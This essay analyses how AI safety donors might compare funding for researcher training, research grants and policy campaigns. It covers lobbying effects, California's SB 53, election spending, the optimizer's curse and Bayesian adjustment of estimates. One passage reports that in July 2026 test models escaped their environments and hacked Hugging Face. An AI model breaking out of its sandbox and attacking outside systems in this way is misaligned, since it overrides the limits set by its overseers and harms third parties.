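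Blocking a policy is about 24 times as effective as supporting one, though Kang warns that the gap may disappear in a model with a different form. The gap makes new safety rules hard to pass, but it helps safety groups defend existing rules, for instance against a federal law that would override the states. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes an analysis of the 2009 climate bill, which also found that lobbying by companies that expected to lose money was significantly more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain.

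Kang's estimates cover only policies already introduced in Congress. They leave out the work of getting an idea into a bill, which is much of what AI policy groups do. So 0.05 points for $3 million probably underestimates the effect of a think tank that drafts a rule nobody else would have written, but it is a useful warning for a donor who plans to add money to lobbying that many others already fund.

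### Climate charities and the 45Q tax credit

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, has tried to estimate the whole chain from donation to result. Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh (2021), in *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*, looked back at a 2018 campaign by the Clean Air Task Force (CATF). CATF had spent about $4 million to help expand 45Q, an American tax credit for capturing carbon dioxide. The estimate assumes:

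- a 5 percent chance that the expansion would have been delayed without CATF
- a delay of two years in that case
- a 50 percent chance that the credit has no effect at all

The first and third assumptions together leave 2.5 percent of the projected benefit. Even so, the campaign averted carbon dioxide in the United States at a cost of $1.63 per tonne. Working backwards, that is about 2.5 million tonnes in expectation, out of the 98 million the credit would avert over the two years if it worked as projected. If the credit also made carbon capture cheaper around the world, the cost would fall to $0.11 per tonne. Ackva and colleagues then assumed that CATF's average project is a tenth as good as this one, and arrived at about $1 per tonne.

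Their calculation allows for the chance that the credit does nothing but not for the chance that it raises emissions. Critics found this to be an important exception to the claim that the assumptions are extremely conservative. A subsidy for carbon capture could keep coal plants open that wind and solar power would otherwise have replaced, and companies sell much of the captured carbon dioxide to oil producers, who use it to extract more oil. If there were a 40 percent chance that the credit worked and a 10 percent chance that it did equal harm, the domestic cost would rise from $1.63 to $2.72. If both chances were 25 percent, the expected benefit would be zero.

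Critics also doubted that the cost of carbon capture would fall by 10 percent with each doubling of capacity, because the plants are large, one-off engineering projects. Coal companies were also already lobbying for the credit, so it was less clear that a charity was needed. Defenders replied that a credible environmental group could win over politicians who would dismiss a coal company, and that the technology's real use is in cement, chemicals and other industries that are hard to clean up. Ackva and colleagues say such estimates "are clearly wrong" and serve only to illustrate the reasoning, and Founders Pledge didn't base its grants to CATF on this one.

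Later events also raised doubts about how long policies last. In 2025 Congress cut support for renewable energy, though it kept tax credits for newer technologies. In *This Moment in Climate Action*, Ackva, Yang and colleagues (2025) concluded that climate groups had overestimated support for their policies and invested too little outside progressive circles. According to Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025*, right-of-centre groups working on climate and clean energy together received only about $30 million a year. The fund gave one of these groups $1 million to coordinate the defence of a federal loan office, which survived.

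It is hard to establish whether the grant saved the office, as with other claims of this kind, but the reasoning behind the grant applies to AI. A law with a 20 percent chance of repeal each year lasts five years on average, and one with a 10 percent chance lasts ten. Winning a second party's support could therefore double a law's value by halving its yearly risk of repeal.

### What SB 53 achieved

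California's SB 53 was the first American law aimed at the most capable AI models. It followed the failure of SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models, hire outside auditors every year, and keep the ability to shut a model down quickly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Both chambers passed the bill. Eight California members of Congress opposed it in a letter that called the dangers "hypothetical" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

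Newsom then convened a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others check. Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53 as a narrower bill, mainly to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he added disclosure rules based on the report (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The bill then got weaker. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that safety and liability provisions disappeared after the industry lobbied, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects. Newsom signed the bill that September.

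Large developers must now publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The law contains no shutdown or audit requirements. ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This reliance on whistleblowers makes their narrower protection a more serious loss than it may appear.

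SB 53's first real test went badly. In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, none of these incidents triggered the law, and OpenAI disclosed its own voluntarily. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* adds that the incident probably also fell below the reporting thresholds in New York and Illinois, and that the three laws require little more than a summary even when they apply. Wiener told Pho that the narrower law had been a mistake. The state won't publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the law has revealed anything companies would otherwise have kept secret.

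SB 53's indirect effects may be larger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026) reports that it inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. But New York was already considering its own bill, the RAISE Act, when Newsom signed SB 53 (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), so California's example can't fully explain these laws. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to work on stricter rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies had until mid-November to recommend policies on mandatory outside checks and emergency shutdowns. In December the attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill that would set "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*). The hacks probably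 did more than SB 53 to prompt the order and the bill. They were the kind of rare opening that Teles and Schmitt describe, though it helped that California already had draft language and people who knew the subject.

It is unclear how much of this a donor can credit to the groups it funds. Encode AI, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project, all advocacy organisations, sponsored SB 53. They worked with a senator who had already decided to legislate, a governor who wanted something milder than SB 1047, and a panel of well-known experts. Anthropic also endorsed the bill. Without the groups, Senator Wiener might have passed much the same law, or the effort to legislate might have ended with the veto of SB 1047.

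Suppose they made the law 10 percentage points likelier, and that it averts two microdooms a year for five years. That is only one microdoom in expectation. If SB 53 also raises the chance of a later law worth 1,000 microdooms by five points, the total becomes

0.1 × (10 + 50) = 6 microdooms

and most of the value comes from the later law. But if passing a weak law satisfied legislators and lowered the later law's chances by five points, the total would be −4. The events of autumn 2026 are evidence against the second possibility, at least in California.

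### Money in the 2026 midterms

Election spending is a less direct way to change policy, because the candidate has to win and then make a difference in office. Hashim and Irwin report that by mid-October 2026 the industry-backed committee Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and had more than $20 million left. The committee reported no new donations for the quarter, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million donation after staff protested.

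On the other side, the Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener's run for Congress. Excluding Public First's earlier spending, these sums total $8.2 million, the same amount Leading the Future spent against a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature.

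Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The industry's money may have helped defeat a candidate without changing how the seat's next occupant will vote. It may also have frightened other legislators away from the subject, or drawn more safety donors into politics, as Hashim and Irwin think it did. Counting election wins and losses wouldn't show whether any of this happened. Most of Leading the Future's recent spending went to races that weren't competitive, where a committee can back many winners without affecting the results.

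A donor can still make a rough estimate. Suppose $3 million raises a candidate's chance of winning by three percentage points, and having that person in Congress raises the chance of a strong federal law by half a point. The donation then raises the law's chances by 0.015 points. If the law would avert 5,000 microdooms, the donation averts 0.75, at a cost of $4 million per microdoom. The donation's estimated value is much higher if the candidate would write the law rather than just vote for it, which is the best argument for supporting someone like Wiener.

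### How much probability equals a researcher

To compare policy with research, a funder can express both in microdooms. If a researcher's career averts m microdooms, a campaign is worth as much as n careers when

Δp = (n × m + H) / (r × L)

If a research career averts 16 microdooms (m = 16), which is the earlier and probably too high estimate, and its full cost is about $1.6 million, research averts a microdoom for about $100,000. The $2 million campaign would have to avert 20 microdooms to match that, but it averts only three. It would have to raise the law's chances by 10.5 percentage points instead of two. If a career averts 1.6 microdooms, the campaign is the better choice, because it then needs to raise the law's chances by only 1.5 points.

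The table shows the required change in probability for other laws, ignoring backlash.

| Risk the law would avert over its lifetime | If a career averts 16 microdooms | If a career averts 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 microdooms | 20 points | 2 points |
| 1,000 microdooms | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| 10,000 microdooms | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |

A funder who distrusts microdooms can instead estimate how many research careers would reduce risk as much as the law. If the estimate is 200, each percentage point added to the law's chance of passing is worth two careers. Alexander's respondents valued a typical policy staff member at 0.7 researchers and an exceptional one at 15, presumably by making a similar comparison.

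State policy may pass this test more easily than most because few people work on it. Moses cites an estimate by Nikola Jurkovic that 15 full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California. At $200,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year and would have to avert 30 microdooms a year to match research at $100,000 per microdoom. They could do this by raising the chance of passing a law worth 1,000 microdooms by three percentage points a year. Kang's diminishing returns also suggest that a sixteenth person would add more than another lobbyist on an issue that already has hundreds.

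Policy has its own delays, though. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that faster action requires a two-thirds vote, inclusion in the budget or an order from the governor. The US Justice Department also has a task force that targets state AI laws, which could shorten the time a new one stays in force.

### When policy and research need each other

Policy work and research can each depend on the other. A law that requires safety tests does little if nobody has a test that works, and a company may ignore a good test if using it would delay a release. Suppose a law has a 20 percent chance of passing, a reliable test has a 50 percent chance of existing by then, and the two are useful only together. The chance of having both is 10 percent. Raising the law's chances by ten points adds five points to that, while raising the test's chances by ten points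 adds only two. Policy work is the better investment here because the law is less likely than the test, and research would be better if the law were the more likely of the two.

California is moving towards the second situation. Ziosi and co-authors say the state needs to strengthen the field of researchers and auditors who can evaluate AI systems. One new law creates a voluntary class of government-approved auditors, with criteria due by May 2027, and another sets up a registry for AI auditors from 2029. If the next bill makes audits mandatory, these researchers and auditors could be worth much more than they are today, so funding evaluation research now is partly a bet on that bill.

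Research and policy work can also substitute for each other. If research makes a safeguard so cheap that every company adopts it, a law requiring it adds little.

### Whose policies get funded

Much of the new money for AI safety comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement behind much of this giving has grown too close to those companies to lead the effort to restrain them. The ties extend to staff as well as donors. Of the 13 people who wrote the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, one now works at Anthropic, two work at Coefficient Giving, and a fourth joined the state agency that receives incident reports. A member of the report's advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

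None of this proves that anyone changed their advice, and people who understand AI well enough to regulate it have often worked with those who build it. Public First, which Anthropic backs, also gave money to a committee supporting Wiener, who writes rules that Anthropic has to follow. A subtler bias seems more likely. Donors with AI shares may sincerely prefer disclosure rules, which cost a leading company little, to liability, licensing or a pause, which could cost it a lot. They may also gain from some regulation. When OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, Fortune (2026) raised the possibility of a "regulatory moat" that protects large companies from smaller competitors.

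This bias affects which laws people apply the formula to. If donors fund ten groups that work on transparency and none that work on liability, liability will look politically hopeless partly because nobody is working on it. A donor without AI shares may therefore find neglected opportunities among the policies that AI companies like least. Policy groups can protect themselves by limiting how much of their budget comes from donors who hold AI shares, and by publishing who pays for what. A funder can check its portfolio by asking which of the policies it supports would lower the value of its donors' shares.

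## Comparing the three options under uncertainty

Suppose a donor could spend $1 million on extra places at a fellowship like MATS, grants that move established researchers onto alignment, or a campaign for a law that requires safety tests. The formulas from earlier sections give each option a value, although most of the inputs are illustrative.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a fellowship place | $40,800 | MATS's marginal cost |
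| Fellows who enter the field and stay | 80%, or 60% without the program | The 60% is illustrative |
| Trained people who add a filled post | 75% | Illustrative |
| Length of a trainee's career | Ten years, starting in a year | Illustrative |
| Value of a trainee's year, compared with an established researcher's | 0.8 | Illustrative |
| Cost of employing a trainee | $150,000 a year | Illustrative |
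| Share of that cost that would otherwise have paid for research grants | 50% | Illustrative |
| Cost of adding a year of established research | $200,000 | Illustrative |
| Research discount rate | 20% a year | CAIS's model |
| Microdooms averted by a ten-year career that starts now | 1.6 | Illustrative |
| Campaign's effect on the law's chances | 1 percentage point | Illustrative |
| Microdooms the law averts | 50 a year for four years | Illustrative |
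| Expected harm from a backlash | 0.5 microdooms | Illustrative |

### The calculation

The donor's $1 million buys 24.5 fellowship places. These add 4.9 researchers to the field and 3.7 filled posts. At a 20 percent discount rate, ten years of work that start a year from now count as 3.57 years, so the posts provide 13.1 discounted years of work.

Employing a trainee for a year also costs $150,000, which could have bought three quarters of a year from an established researcher. If half of the salary money would otherwise have gone to such grants, the field loses 0.375 of an established researcher's year for each year a trainee works. The trainee's year is worth 0.8 on the same scale, so the net gain is 0.425, and the program produces 13.1 × 0.425 = 5.6 discounted research years.

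The research grants add five years of work. If half of it happens this year and half next year, it counts as 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 discounted years.

The campaign averts 0.01 × 50 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 microdooms. To compare this with research, the donor needs to know how much risk a year of research averts. A ten-year research career that starts now counts as 4.5 discounted years, so if it averts 1.6 microdooms, each discounted year averts about 0.36.

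| Option | Discounted research years | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|---|
| Training program | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Research grant | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Policy campaign | 4.2 (equivalent) | 1.5 |

The training program ranks first, and its figure doesn't include the benefit of helping fellows who would have entered the field anyway start sooner. But it beats the campaign by only a third, and several of the inputs could easily be wrong by more than that.

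### Where the ranking changes

The table below changes one input at a time until another option catches up with the training program.

| Input | Value used | Break-even value | Option that catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows who would have entered anyway | 60% | 64% | Grant |
| Cost of a fellowship place | $40,800 | $50,600 | Grant |
| Trainee salaries that would have paid for grants | 50% | 61% | Grant |
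| Research discount rate | 20% | 25% | Grant |
| Cost of adding a year of established research | $200,000 | $180,000 | Grant |
| Microdooms averted by a career | 1.6 | 1.2 | Campaign |
| Campaign's effect on the law's chances | 1 point | 1.25 points | Campaign |

Some of these changes may already have happened. A technical place at MATS could now cost up to $75,000, and at that price the program would avert 1.1 microdooms and rank last.

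The source of trainees' salaries matters even more. If AI companies pay the salaries, or if the money would otherwise sit unspent because funders lack good proposals, the program averts 3.8 microdooms. If every dollar comes out of research grants, the program averts only 0.2. A donor could learn a lot by asking the organisations that hire trainees where the salary money comes from and what would otherwise happen to it.

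The choice between research and policy depends mostly on the value of a research career. At the microdoom model's figure of 16 microdooms per career, the program averts 20, the grant 16 and the campaign still 1.5.

### How uncertainty multiplies

The estimate for the training program is the product of five uncertain quantities: the researchers added per million dollars, the share who add a filled post, the discounted years in each post, the net value of each year, and the risk that a research year removes. Suppose the donor's 90 percent interval for each spans a factor of ten, for example from 0.3 to 3 times the best guess.

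Multiplying the five lowest values together and the five highest values together would give a range of 100,000, but independent errors rarely all point the same way. If each quantity is log-normal, its logarithm has a standard deviation of ln(10)/3.29, or about 0.70. The variances of the logarithms add up, so the product has a standard deviation of

√5 × 0.70 = 1.565

on the log scale. Its 90 percent interval spans a factor of e^(3.29 × 1.565), or about 170. In general, n such factors give an interval that spans 10^√n.

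For the training program, this gives a range of 0.15 to 26 microdooms. Multiplying the best guesses gives the median of 2.0 microdooms, but the mean is 6.8, about 3.4 times as high. Nearly half of that mean comes from the most favourable 5 percent of cases.

This creates a problem for a donor who wants to maximise expected value. Suppose two options both have a median of 2 microdooms, but one has only a single uncertain factor. That option has a mean of 2.6, while the other has a mean of 6.8. The more uncertain option looks 2.7 times as good just because the donor knows less about it.

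### Errors that cancel

If AI is only a tenth as dangerous as the donor assumed, and all three options therefore avert a tenth as much risk, the program averts 0.2 microdooms, the grant 0.16 and the campaign 0.15, so the ranking stays the same. An error in the value of a research year changes the estimates for the program and the grant by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect how those two compare, but it does affect how each compares with the campaign.

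Errors that the options don't share can make a comparison less certain than the separate estimates. If the program and the grant each depend on five factors and share only one, the ratio of their values depends on the other eight. The interval for that ratio spans a factor of about 670, and the chance that the program is better than the grant is only 54 percent. If they share three factors, the interval narrows to a factor of 100, but the chance rises only to 56 percent because the two estimates are so close.

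Finding out how many fellows would have entered the field anyway would therefore help a donor choose between training and grants. A better forecast of AI risk would not, by itself, help with that choice.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even when every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, because an option is more likely to rank first if the error in its estimate is in its favour.

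Suppose three options are equally good, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 too high on average. The bias shrinks when the options really differ, as the corrected figures from Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, show:

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
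|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With an error of 1.565 on the log scale, the donor would typically overestimate the best-looking of three equally good options by a factor of nearly four. With 30 equally good proposals, the factor would be about 24. Looking at more proposals still helps if some are better than others, but the estimate for the best-looking one becomes less reliable.

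The curse also favours options that are hard to evaluate. *The best cause will disappoint you* simulates a charity evaluator who compares 15 well-studied programs with 15 speculative ones. The two groups have the same average true value and the same spread, but the estimation errors for the speculative programs are four times as large. A speculative program ranked first 93 percent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. An evaluator who ignored the speculative programs would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

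That result depends on the two groups having the same spread of true values. It is still a warning for a donor comparing a fellowship, whose costs and placements are fairly well known, with a campaign whose effect on a vote is mostly a guess.

### Adjusting an estimate towards a prior

The usual remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a belief about how good such options tend to be. Holden Karnofsky argued for this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). One of his examples is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews then gets 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70.

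The weight a cost-effectiveness estimate deserves depends on the likely size of its error, just as the weight of a rating depends on the number of reviews. When the prior and the error are both normally distributed, the adjusted estimate is an average of the prior and the original estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the details for GiveWell.

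Suppose a proposal looks 100 times as good as the funder's benchmark. The estimate has an error of 1.565 on the log scale, and the prior is centred on the benchmark with a spread of 1. The estimate gets a weight of

1 / (1 + 1.565²) = 0.29

so the adjusted logarithm is 0.29 × ln(100) = 1.34, and the proposal is about 3.8 times as good as the benchmark. This is the median, and the mean is about 5.4 times.

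The adjustment can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a campaign looks 15 times as good as the benchmark, with an error of 1.565, while a grant looks five times as good, with an error of 0.70. After the adjustment, the campaign is 2.2 times as good as the benchmark and the grant is 2.9 times as good.

The right discount for a speculative estimate depends on how large its error is, how strong the prior is and how far apart the estimate and the prior are, so a flat cut of, say, 90 percent can't replace adjusting toward the prior. An extravagant claim can even be worth less than a modest one if its error grows just as fast. In one of Karnofsky's examples, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X has an error with a standard deviation of X. The adjusted value is X / (X² + 1), which is 0.5 for an estimate of 1 but only 0.01 for an estimate of 100.

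### Where the prior comes from

Nobody knows the average effect of an alignment grant, unlike the average rating on a beer website. The result in the example above depends heavily on the prior's spread. With a spread of 0.5, the proposal that looked 100 times as good as the benchmark is estimated to be 1.5 times as good, and with a spread of 2 it is estimated to be 17 times as good.

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that the Bayesian remedy replaces a hard problem with a harder one. The remedy works for an organisation with many past estimates and accurately measured results, but in speculative areas the prior would just be another guess. Karnofsky himself thought funders could rarely make the adjustment with an explicit formula, and relied on intuition instead. Coverage Critic replies that adjusting by intuition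 is ordinary critical thinking and shouldn't gain credibility from being called Bayesian.

A funder with many proposals can use hierarchical Bayesian analysis to estimate the prior from the proposals themselves, which is somewhat better than guessing it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions that its author's paper, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, also used this method. Two grantmakers could score the same 100 proposals without consulting each other, and their disagreements would show roughly how large the errors are. If the variance of the log scores is 3.45 and the errors account for 2.45 of it, the true values have a variance of 1. But if both grantmakers make the same mistakes, the errors will look smaller than they are, and the funder will trust the scores too much.

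The shape of the prior matters as well as its spread. Toby Ord, a philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, replied to Karnofsky that some quantities are neither normal nor log-normal. Charities can do harm, for example, which a log-normal distribution rules out. Heavy tails make an even larger difference. Suppose the true values follow a Pareto distribution in which 10 percent of options produce 90 percent of the total. With the same log-normal error, the adjustment then divides any very high estimate by about 13, however high it is:

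| Estimate, as a multiple of the benchmark | After adjustment, log-normal prior | After adjustment, Pareto prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 | About 8 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 76 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 760 |

A funder who uses a log-normal prior when the true values are heavy-tailed will therefore dismiss the rare exceptional project that hits-based giving depends on. The opposite mistake is to trust an extreme estimate when the estimation errors, not the true values, are heavy-tailed. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) describes how a Bayesian discounts extreme observations in that case. If a few estimates are absurdly high because someone misread a number or left out a step, an estimate of 10,000 times the benchmark is more likely to be one of those errors than a real discovery.

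Similar doubts apply to estimates of AI risk itself. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* simulates an evaluator who ranks 100 threats and is typically wrong by up to a factor of 100. In the median run, the evaluator overestimates the top threat by a factor of about 60,000. According to the post, this result depends on an assumed distribution of threats that nobody can check, and shared errors would probably weaken the effect. If AI risk were overestimated like this, all three options would lose most of their value, but their ranking would barely change. The overestimate would matter much more to a donor who is also considering global health.

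### When the model may be wrong

Putting a range on every input still leaves structural uncertainty, which can greatly change a model's results. *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* (Jackson, Thompson and Sharples, 2009) examines a comparison of two operations for a swollen aorta. At £20,000 per QALY, the newer operation had a 1.1 percent chance of being cost-effective. Changing any one of three assumptions about death rates after surgery raised this to between 2 and 8 percent, and changing all three raised it to 52 percent.

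In scenario analysis, researchers present all the results and leave readers to decide which assumptions are plausible. Jackson and colleagues prefer *model averaging*, which weights each model by how well it fits or predicts the data and then averages the results.

Testing a model requires data on something it predicts. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, point out that health economists almost never observe a model's final output, the lifetime costs and benefits of each choice. AI safety funders don't observe catastrophes averted either. Strong and colleagues suggest dividing a model into parts and asking whether each part would give the right answer if its inputs were right.

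The formula for the cost of an additional researcher fails this test because it omits fellows who take jobs that others would have had. The worked comparison accounts for them with an assumption that 75 percent of trained people each add one to the number of filled posts. Bojke, Claxton and colleagues (2006) recommend representing uncertainty about a model's structure as a parameter in this way. Analysts can then calculate the value of resolving that uncertainty.

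Some mistakes won't occur to anybody. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculation gives the probability of an event X only on the condition that the argument A behind it is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster in that case, the total risk is about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a mistake.

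The same reasoning usually lowers a very high estimate of a grant's value. If the model of the training program has a 30 percent chance of being badly wrong, and the program would then achieve nothing, the program's expected value falls from 2.0 to 1.4 microdooms. That would put it below the grant and the campaign, unless the donor had similar doubts about the models for those two options.

A 30 percent chance isn't especially pessimistic, since a calculation with ten steps, each with a 5 percent chance of a serious mistake, has a 40 percent chance of at least one. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88 percent of spreadsheets in real use. In Smith and Winkler's original paper, a faulty simulation put the average disappointment at 0.22 instead of 0.54.

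A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. For example, a donor could estimate the campaign's effect with the formula and then check how often similar campaigns have succeeded.

### Changing the assumptions

The table below shows the results of the worked comparison under different assumptions about the field's growth, the deadline and possible harm. All figures are microdooms averted per $1 million.

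| Assumption | Training program | Research grant | Policy campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| The field grows by 50% a year | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Research keeps its value however large the field is | 5.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| The deadline is in two years | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 30% chance that research does equal harm | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 25% chance that the law does equal harm | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

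On the microdoom model's logarithmic curve, if the field grows by 25 percent a year, the value of research falls by 20 percent a year, the same as the discount rate in the original comparison. If the field grows by 50 percent a year, the value falls by a third each year, which reduces the training program's value most because its benefits come last. On a linear curve, with no other reason to discount, later years keep their full value and the training program is worth far more than the other two options.

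If the deadline is two years away, the fellows work for only one year before it, while the grant is finished in time. The campaign is valued at zero on the assumption that the law takes effect after a year and averts 50 microdooms before the deadline. If the danger is concentrated in the year before the deadline and the law averts all 200 microdooms in that year, the campaign is still worth 1.5.

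Possible harm mainly affects the choice between research and policy. If research has more than about a 12 percent chance of doing as much harm as the good expected of it, the policy campaign becomes a better choice than the training program.

Across the six rows, the program averages 2.0 microdooms, the grant 1.5 and the campaign 1.1. But without the row in which research keeps its value, the grant leads the program by 1.4 to 1.3. We have no data for weighting the rows, so the average mostly reflects the choice of scenarios. The grant at least never does very badly unless research itself may be harmful.

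### One model or several

Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) suggests a different way to handle models that disagree, called *cluster thinking*. It looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of any that is very uncertain, however large the number it produces. *Sequence thinking* instead follows a single chain of best guesses to its conclusion.

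His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards space colonisation. A sequence thinker might halve the vaccine estimate twice and cut the space estimate by 95, 75, 80 and 95 percent in turn. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, which is easy to reach when the estimate includes everyone who might ever live in space. A cluster thinker would count the high estimate as one weak point in its favour and would probably choose the vaccines, which have better evidence and a better track record.

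For the donor with $1 million, training comes out slightly ahead in the worked calculation. But fellowships produce far more graduates than the field has new jobs, which counts against funding extra places. Hiring managers say they lack senior people, which favours grants to established researchers, and the leaders surveyed in February 2026 wanted more resources for policy. A cluster thinker, who weighs several lines of evidence instead of relying on one calculation, would probably not choose the fellowship.

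Karnofsky argued that successful forecasters also combine several models. A commenter under *The best cause will disappoint you* objected that forecasters combine predictions, whereas cluster thinking combines decisions. This difference can change which option a donor chooses. Suppose a donor puts 90 percent on a model in which a campaign is worth 1 and a grant 2, and 10 percent on a model in which the campaign is worth 100 and the grant 2. Averaging the predictions favors the campaign, which is worth 10.9 on average compared with 2 for the grant. Choosing the option with the most weight behind it favors the grant, because it is the better option in the model that has 90 percent of the weight.

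The better rule depends on where the 100 comes from. If it comes from a careful study of a rare but real opportunity, voting discards the most important fact the donor has. If it comes from multiplying several guesses, limiting its influence is a crude form of the Bayesian adjustment and will often lead to a better choice. Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for decisions, and sequence thinking for discussion and finding new ideas because sequence thinking makes the assumptions visible. A donor can use the formula to find the inputs that matter most, then investigate those before giving the result much weight.

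### What information is worth

Suppose option A is certainly worth 10 units. Option B has a 20 percent chance of being worth 40 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected value is 8. Without more information, a donor should choose A. If the donor could first find out whether B will work, they would choose B in the 20 percent of cases where it does and A in the rest:

0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16

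The *value of information* is the difference between 16 and 10, or 6 units. The value depends on how reliable the information is:

| How often the test gives the right answer | Value of information |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 |
| 90% | 4.6 |
| 80% | 3.2 |
| 60% | 0.4 |

Information that couldn't change the decision has no value. If A were worth 45, there would be no point in investigating B.

Waiting for an answer also reduces the value of acting on it. At a 20 percent discount rate, perfect information is still worth waiting two years for, since the 16 units would then be worth 10.2 (16 × 0.8²), but not three years, when they would be worth 8.2. A donor who expects a deadline soon should mostly pay for evidence that arrives within months.

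Staged grants put this into practice. Say the donor spends a fifth of the money on a first stage of B, which reveals whether B will work. If it will, the donor pays for the rest and gets 40 units. Otherwise, the remaining four fifths go to A and produce 8. The expected value is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 8 = 14.4 units, compared with 10 for A alone. Even a first stage that is right 80 percent of the time gives 11.8. Staging works less well when a project needs secure funding to hire good people, because uncertain funding may cause the failure that the donor is testing for.

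The same calculation shows what an evaluation of a training program is worth. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that 40, 60 or 75 percent of fellows would have entered the field anyway. The program would avert 4.0, 2.0 or 0.5 microdooms per $1 million, or 2.2 on average, so the funder would choose it over the grant. If the funder knew the true figure, it would switch to the grant in the third case and avert 2.5 on average. For a funder about to spend $50 million, knowing the true figure is worth as much as another $8.6 million of training. A lottery among borderline applicants would estimate the figure less exactly, but it would cost far less than $8.6 million.

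Finding out who pays trainees' salaries may be worth even more. If the salaries are equally likely to displace research grants dollar for dollar or not at all, finding out is worth 0.7 microdooms per $1 million, nearly twice as much as learning the entry rates. It is also cheaper, since employers and funders already know much of the answer.

The value of such information grows with the budget. A donor with $1 million would gain about $170,000 from knowing the entry rate and could hardly pay for a proper study. Large funders should therefore pay for these evaluations and publish the results so that every other donor can use them for free.

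### Whether to spread the money

Diminishing returns are the best reason to support more than one option. Suppose the first $1 million spent on each option averts as many microdooms as in the worked comparison, and each option's total then grows with the square root of spending. A funder who puts $10 million into training alone averts 6.3 microdooms. The best split is about $4.5 million for training, $2.9 million for grants and $2.5 million for policy, which averts 9.4. An equal split averts 9.3, so under these assumptions nearly all of the gain comes from spreading the money rather than from getting the shares exactly right.

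This argument is much weaker for small donors, because returns depend on total spending. Adding $1 million to a field with a budget of $1.85 billion hardly changes the returns to research or training. A small donor can give it all to the best option and let larger funders balance spending across the options. State policy is an exception because it has about 15 full-time staff, so $1 million would be a large increase.

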